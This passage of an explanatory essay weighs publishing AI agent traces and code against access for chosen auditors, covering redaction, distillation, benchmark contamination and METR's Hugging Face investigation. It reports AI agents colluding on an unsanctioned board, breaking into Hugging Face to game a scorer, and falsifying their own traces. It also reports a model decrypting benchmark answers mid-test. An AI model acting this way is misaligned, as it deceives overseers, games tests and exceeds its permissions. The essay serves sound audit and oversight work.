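| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many reports in the backlog are probably recent. Some are probably false alarms, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check.

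In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger after about five months. The dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these discrepancies. The totals are therefore rough, but even 421 fixes is far below the number of reports.

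Open code attracts more reports than its maintainers can handle, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. However, the figures don't show that closed code is safer, because Anthropic's count covers only open-source projects. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested AI agents on Windows components that contained 64 vulnerable functions, without the source code. Codex found 61, Claude Code found 49, and the researchers' own system found all 64. Their system also found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows. Codex and Claude Code could not confirm any flaw with a working demonstration unless they had extra tools, so closed code may still slow an attacker down. The researchers could not measure by how much, because they had no source code for comparison.

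Owners can also scan their own code without publishing it. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that government departments found more than 400 flaws at these events. By December, AI testing had found over 1,300 flaws in 18 departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). Publishing the code also gives outsiders a chance to find what the owner missed. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) describes how the security company ControlPlane used Claude to scan 349 public codebases and found problems in two-thirds of them. One codebase contained a working login for the Planning Inspectorate's document store, which had been visible for 18 months. Publishing the code exposed the login, but also allowed ControlPlane to find it.

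Little research exists to settle the argument. DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, a review for the UK government, screened 14,561 academic records and found only 43 that met its criteria.

For agents, the risk depends on whether a flaw is in the code or the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that developers can usually patch software easily, while the only sure way to remove a vulnerability from a language model is to retrain it. A developer can fix a faulty permission check with an update. If the published instructions help someone write a web page that tricks the model, the developer can change the instructions, but the model's weakness will remain. Developers therefore have a reason to enforce important limits in the agent code before publishing it.

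Public code also makes it easier to use agents for defence. Linacre (2026) notes in *Using AI agents effectively without trusting them* that a team can put already-public code in an isolated environment and let an agent work on it for hours. With closed code, the team would first have to work out which parts were too sensitive for the agent to see.

### Passwords and personal data in traces

A trace contains whatever the agent read. The trace of the invoice repair would include the source file and perhaps real customers' names from the test data. If the agent had opened a settings file to see how the program connects to its database, the trace would include the database password too. Developers can check code for passwords before publishing it, but the Planning Inspectorate still missed one. Traces are harder to check because the agent can read new files in every run.

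Shared chatbot conversations give some idea of how often personal data might get into agent traces. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined conversations that users had agreed to share for research. It found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where people might not expect to reveal anything about themselves. Agents could collect more, since they open files that the user has not looked at.

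Redaction software removes names, addresses and passwords, but it can miss some. Suppose a company publishes 10,000 traces, 500 of which contain a password, and its software catches 98% of the passwords. Ten passwords will still become public, and one may be enough for a break-in. Many access keys have a standard format that software can recognise, but a password that someone made up may look like any other word.

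Removing identifiers may not make a person anonymous either, because the remaining details can identify them. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft redaction tool on medical exam cases. By their measure, it failed to protect 74% of the information.

Redaction can also remove evidence. If a company deletes every date from the invoice trace, nobody can tell that the program calculated the due date wrongly. Moving all the dates forward by ten days would hide the real ones and keep the error visible. The invoice would be dated 10 February, and the program would give a due date of 11 March instead of the test's expected 12 March. Similarly, replacing a customer's name with "Customer 14" throughout the trace would let an auditor see that two records belong to the same person.

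### Copying the agent

A competitor can copy open agent code, but the licence may require it to credit the original or share its own changes. AI offers a way around such terms. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) explains that a licence covers the code, but an AI agent can rebuild a program's behaviour in new code. For example, a developer advocate at the database company Neon rebuilt its web console in about half a day for around $100. In March, the maintainer of the text tool chardet rewrote it with Claude and released it under a less restrictive licence. The original author objected, and no court has ruled on whether the licence change was valid.

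Bleasel argues that a copy of a project lacks the original's maintainers and community. When Cloudflare rebuilt the web framework Next.js, outside testers found 24 vulnerabilities in the new version in its first week. Cloudflare's agents now check Next.js for changes every day, so the copy still depends on the original developers' work.

Publishing can also make commercial sense when a company earns its money from something else. OpenAI can give away the Codex harness because most people who use it will pay for an OpenAI model. A startup that sells a harness for other companies' models risks losing much more by publishing it.

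### Training a rival model on traces

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects questions and a stronger model's answers, then trains a weaker model to produce the same answers. Agent traces can also teach the weaker model which file to open or which command to run next. Reasoning traces are especially useful because they include the intermediate steps.

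Publishing even a modest archive of good traces could help a competitor. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The number of problems it solved in a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. However, the researchers had selected the questions carefully, and the result may not carry over from mathematics to agent work.

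When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning. For safety, it also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which meant leaving the model free to write things that OpenAI would not want users to see. Training the model to make its reasoning presentable might make that reasoning less informative.

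Withholding reasoning gives only partial protection, because competitors can still use the service and train on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said DeepSeek, in some prompts, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would provide training material even with the original reasoning hidden. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* also describes extracting reasoning that providers meant to withhold.

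Withholding traces makes distillation harder, because a competitor must then pay to collect outputs through the service and may lose its accounts. It also makes auditing harder, since OpenAI's monitors usually detected more misbehaviour when they could read the full reasoning. A developer could reasonably withhold reasoning from the public archive and still publish the tool calls and results, which the user of a coding agent can often see anyway.

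### Keeping benchmark answers out of training data

Published runs can spoil a benchmark if they end up in the training data of later models. A model might then remember an answer that it is supposed to work out. Traces carry more risk than the questions alone because they contain attempted solutions. Liu even found the grader's actions, including the correct ones, in HAL's airline records.

HAL encrypts its traces to prevent this. Its public collection has 380 encrypted archives. Liu opened 138 of them for the airline and two science benchmarks, and others for the cost analysis, using a script from HAL's website with a fixed passphrase. The encryption is meant to stop programs that collect web text for training, which normally don't run decryption scripts, rather than to keep people out. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), Jacovi and colleagues recommended encrypting test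 data for this reason, together with a licence that forbids redistribution.

This kind of encryption prevents accidental training on the traces, but it can't stop a developer who decrypts them on purpose. It also no longer helps once someone posts a readable copy.

Encrypting the answers may not stop agents from looking them up during a test. Kapoor and colleagues report that in the eight cases where HAL's team caught agents finding official answers online, the answers were on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in research papers. Encryption is only a small obstacle for an agent that can write programs. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Benchmark organisers therefore also need to block access to the answers during the test, or keep some tasks private.

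### Answering reports and correcting old records

Publishing creates work that continues after release. HAL's maintainers posted warnings within five weeks of Liu's report, even though they had archived the project's code repository in July. But they did not correct the traces, so researchers who use them can get wrong results. When Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks with at least two steps, 70% of records reproduced the official result. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

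Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset, with the affected records and a correction rule for each error. People who download the traces would then get the corrections too. This would cost much less than rerunning the agents.

The UK's minimum standard for open code would also suit trace archives. A named owner and a monitored address would give outsiders somewhere to send reports, and an archive that nobody maintains should be labeled as unmaintained. A company can assign staff to this work, but a university group may lose its funding or its students. Before publishing, the group should at least decide who will handle a leaked password, which, unlike a warning, can't wait five weeks for a response.

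### What each safeguard hides from an auditor

Developers can reduce most of these costs by releasing less or releasing it later. Each method removes different evidence.

| Method | What it protects | What an auditor loses | How to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Passwords and personal data | Details that may show whether the agent was right | Use consistent replacements and mark every deletion |
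| Delay | Systems with unfixed flaws, benchmarks still in use | The chance to catch a fault while it affects users | Set a release date and publish a fingerprint at once |
| Sampling | Most customers' data, most of the material for distillation | Rare faults | Choose runs at random and publish the total |
| Partial release | Reasoning, instructions or agent code | Evidence of why the agent acted | List what is missing and keep the inputs and tool results |

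Software companies already delay publishing security flaws. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The same delay would be too long for many agent faults. On 10 April, Anthropic fixed a Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Under this convention, traces showing the bug would have come out around 25 May, more than six weeks too late to help users.

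A developer can delay publication and still make it hard to change the record in the meantime. Anthropic does this with its security findings by publishing a fingerprint of each one before releasing the details. A developer could do the same with traces, though a fingerprint can't show that the original trace was complete.

Sampling works well for estimating how often an agent succeeds, but poorly for finding rare harm. If a fault affects one run in a thousand, a random sample of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of including it. The sample also has to be random. A developer who picks the runs can leave out the embarrassing ones, so an outsider should draw the sample from a numbered list of runs that the developer can no longer change.

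Leaving out part of a trace can make it much less useful, even when it looks nearly complete. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the decisive mistake was much harder to find without the agents' inputs. A developer who has to leave something out should therefore consider which claims outsiders will want to check. To check the claim that the agent repaired the invoice program without touching the test, outsiders need the tool calls and file changes, but not the customer's name or most of the reasoning.

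## Is access for chosen auditors a better route?

A developer that keeps its internal traces private can still show them to a few outside auditors. These auditors may also read unpublished agent code, question staff and test unreleased models. In return, they agree to keep the company's secrets. This avoids most of the drawbacks of publishing, but everyone else has to rely on what the auditors report.

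### Four kinds of access

Much of the debate about what auditors need began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They distinguish four kinds of access. The table applies these categories to the agent that repaired the invoicing program.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
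| Black-box | The ability to set tasks and see the output | How often the agent edits the test in fifty attempts |
| Grey-box | A limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities of different outputs | How close the model came to editing the test when it didn't |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the freedom to retrain it | Whether a little extra training makes it edit tests more often |
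| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results and other information about development | Whether the developer had already seen its agents edit tests |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss failures that the auditor didn't think to look for, and rarely reveal the causes of the ones they find. A company can allow white-box tests without handing over the weights if auditors work through a controlled interface or on its premises. For agents, seeing the developer's private code and internal traces counts as outside-the-box access. A company could therefore give an auditor full access to the model without sharing the evidence of what its agents have done.

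*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) complicates this argument by pointing out that both sides have something to protect. Developers want to guard weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and auditors may want to hide their test questions so that the developer can't train a model on them.

Chosen auditors may also get access too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo asks for access to intermediate versions of a model, its training tasks and rewards, and the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it stands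 to benefit from the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

The best test so far of what chosen auditors can do with agent traces is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they received:

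- About 1,300 traces, each covering one agent's run and including its full reasoning.
- More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an unsanctioned message board.

The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks with no legitimate solution. In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as saying that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. A list of actions would probably not have settled this, since an agent might search the same servers for either reason, but the investigators could also read what the agents wrote before they acted.

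The traces were not entirely reliable. The agents believed that a model would check their records for cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check, and some learned to make a trace show a false result for a command. METR found this in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. Every case it saw was a small, obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who receives a trace directly from the developer's systems therefore has to consider whether the agent or the developer altered it. METR argued in October, according to its *Updates*, that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

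### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had used other unsanctioned boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

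METR also could not reproduce the behaviour, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, even for its own researchers. Without that model, nobody could test how changing an instruction or removing the message board would affect the agents' behaviour.

The investigators depended on OpenAI to choose the traces. OpenAI first gave them about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 traces, some of them duplicates. METR tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But many traces had gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90% of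 that activity. This is a good way to check a set of traces, but METR could use it only because it had a second record to compare them with.

Three people also had far too much to read. Many traces ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens per trace, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all, so METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material. The model missed a large amount of data in an early chart, invented differences between two sets of traces, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

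### What everyone else can verify

Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood's analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report is 37. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The public has these two detailed accounts, plus a timeline from Hugging Face, which had its own records. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents on 13 July, which matches the traces METR read.

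But readers can't recount the agents or examine their motives for themselves. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. OpenAI also removed some quantities and details of how it had trained the internal model. METR marked where it had paraphrased and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers at least know that the auditor considers the published version fair.

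Some findings depend heavily on definitions that readers can't test. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their traces, but its earlier counts, which used looser definitions, gave about 50%. Another researcher with access to the traces could choose a definition and count again.

METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this affected decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how much the wording changed as a result.

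### What METR asked for

METR had set out in July what a fuller investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Three of its questions were missing from the agreement with OpenAI:

- Was the incident part of a wider pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
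- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could the developer correct it?

Each requires different access. An investigator would need records of other incidents for the first, a working copy of the model for the second and the training history for the third. METR has since published a broader proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

### Auditors inside the companies

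An auditor already inside a company does not have to negotiate access after each incident. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged the same. The companies described their arrangements in October and November, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

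| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | Questions agreed with each team |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Each team publishes its findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

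EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has Anthropic equipment and can use the company's internal tools. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI gives different outside auditors different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating. Transluce makes Docent, the program HAL's team used to read traces. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withheld an important set of traces, Apollo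 could say that its conclusions did not cover them.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. The difference matters most for problems nobody expected, because an auditor limited to an agreed question may have to ask permission before following a strange trace from one team's experiment to another's. OpenAI has more organisations looking, with different methods, which could partly make up for the narrower scope.

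### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers and users of AI to keep logs, whether or not they have invited an auditor. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that repairs an invoicing program would not normally count as high-risk.

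The logs have to help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. The Act does not require a full trace or the model's reasoning. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a job applicant complains seven months after a rejection, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

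These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request but must keep them confidential. They can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The Act gives the public no right to see either. Someone affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role, but this explanation provides much less information than a trace.

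The Act treats general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, separately. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such a model in certain cases. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. These experts would not need the developer's invitation.

### Invited and uninvited auditors

Chosen auditors have found things that no public archive would have shown. METR's list of updates describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. A company has good reason to keep such vulnerabilities private until it has fixed them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the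 models' full reasoning, and then approved which private information METR could disclose. Four competitors would be unlikely to publish that material.

Sharing secrets with an auditor still carries some risk. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and uses codenames for the most sensitive projects. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

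Critics worry more about independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that opponents have attacked some evaluators for their links to the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with risks from AI. So some people who need an auditor's report may not believe it, even if the auditor is honest.

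METR says it relies on donations and took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, which answers part of this criticism. But it still depends on OpenAI for access to the company's traces. METR also now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers. The Commission's experts would not need a company's invitation, but they would need the same rare skills.

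Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but without such standards an AI evaluator's verdict rests largely on judgement, and other researchers can't improve the methods if they never see the evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing as much as possible, and it would hold even if every chosen auditor were completely independent.

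Public release also reaches people nobody would have thought to appoint as auditors, such as Liu, who found the errors in HAL's leaderboard without being asked. Those errors were in ordinary grading and bookkeeping, which an auditor hired to look for dangerous behaviour might never examine. But while the public could read HAL's benchmark traces, it has nothing comparable from inside OpenAI, where the best evidence about the Hugging Face attack was.

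Access for chosen auditors is therefore the better route for internal reasoning, unreleased models and unfixed flaws, but it is a poor substitute for publishing benchmark traces and agent code that a developer could safely release. The two can also be combined. After an investigation like METR's, the auditors could publish the definitions and prompts they used to classify traces, along with a random sample of redacted traces so that others could test those definitions and prompts. They could also publish a fingerprint of the full dataset, so a later investigator could confirm that the company had supplied the same records.
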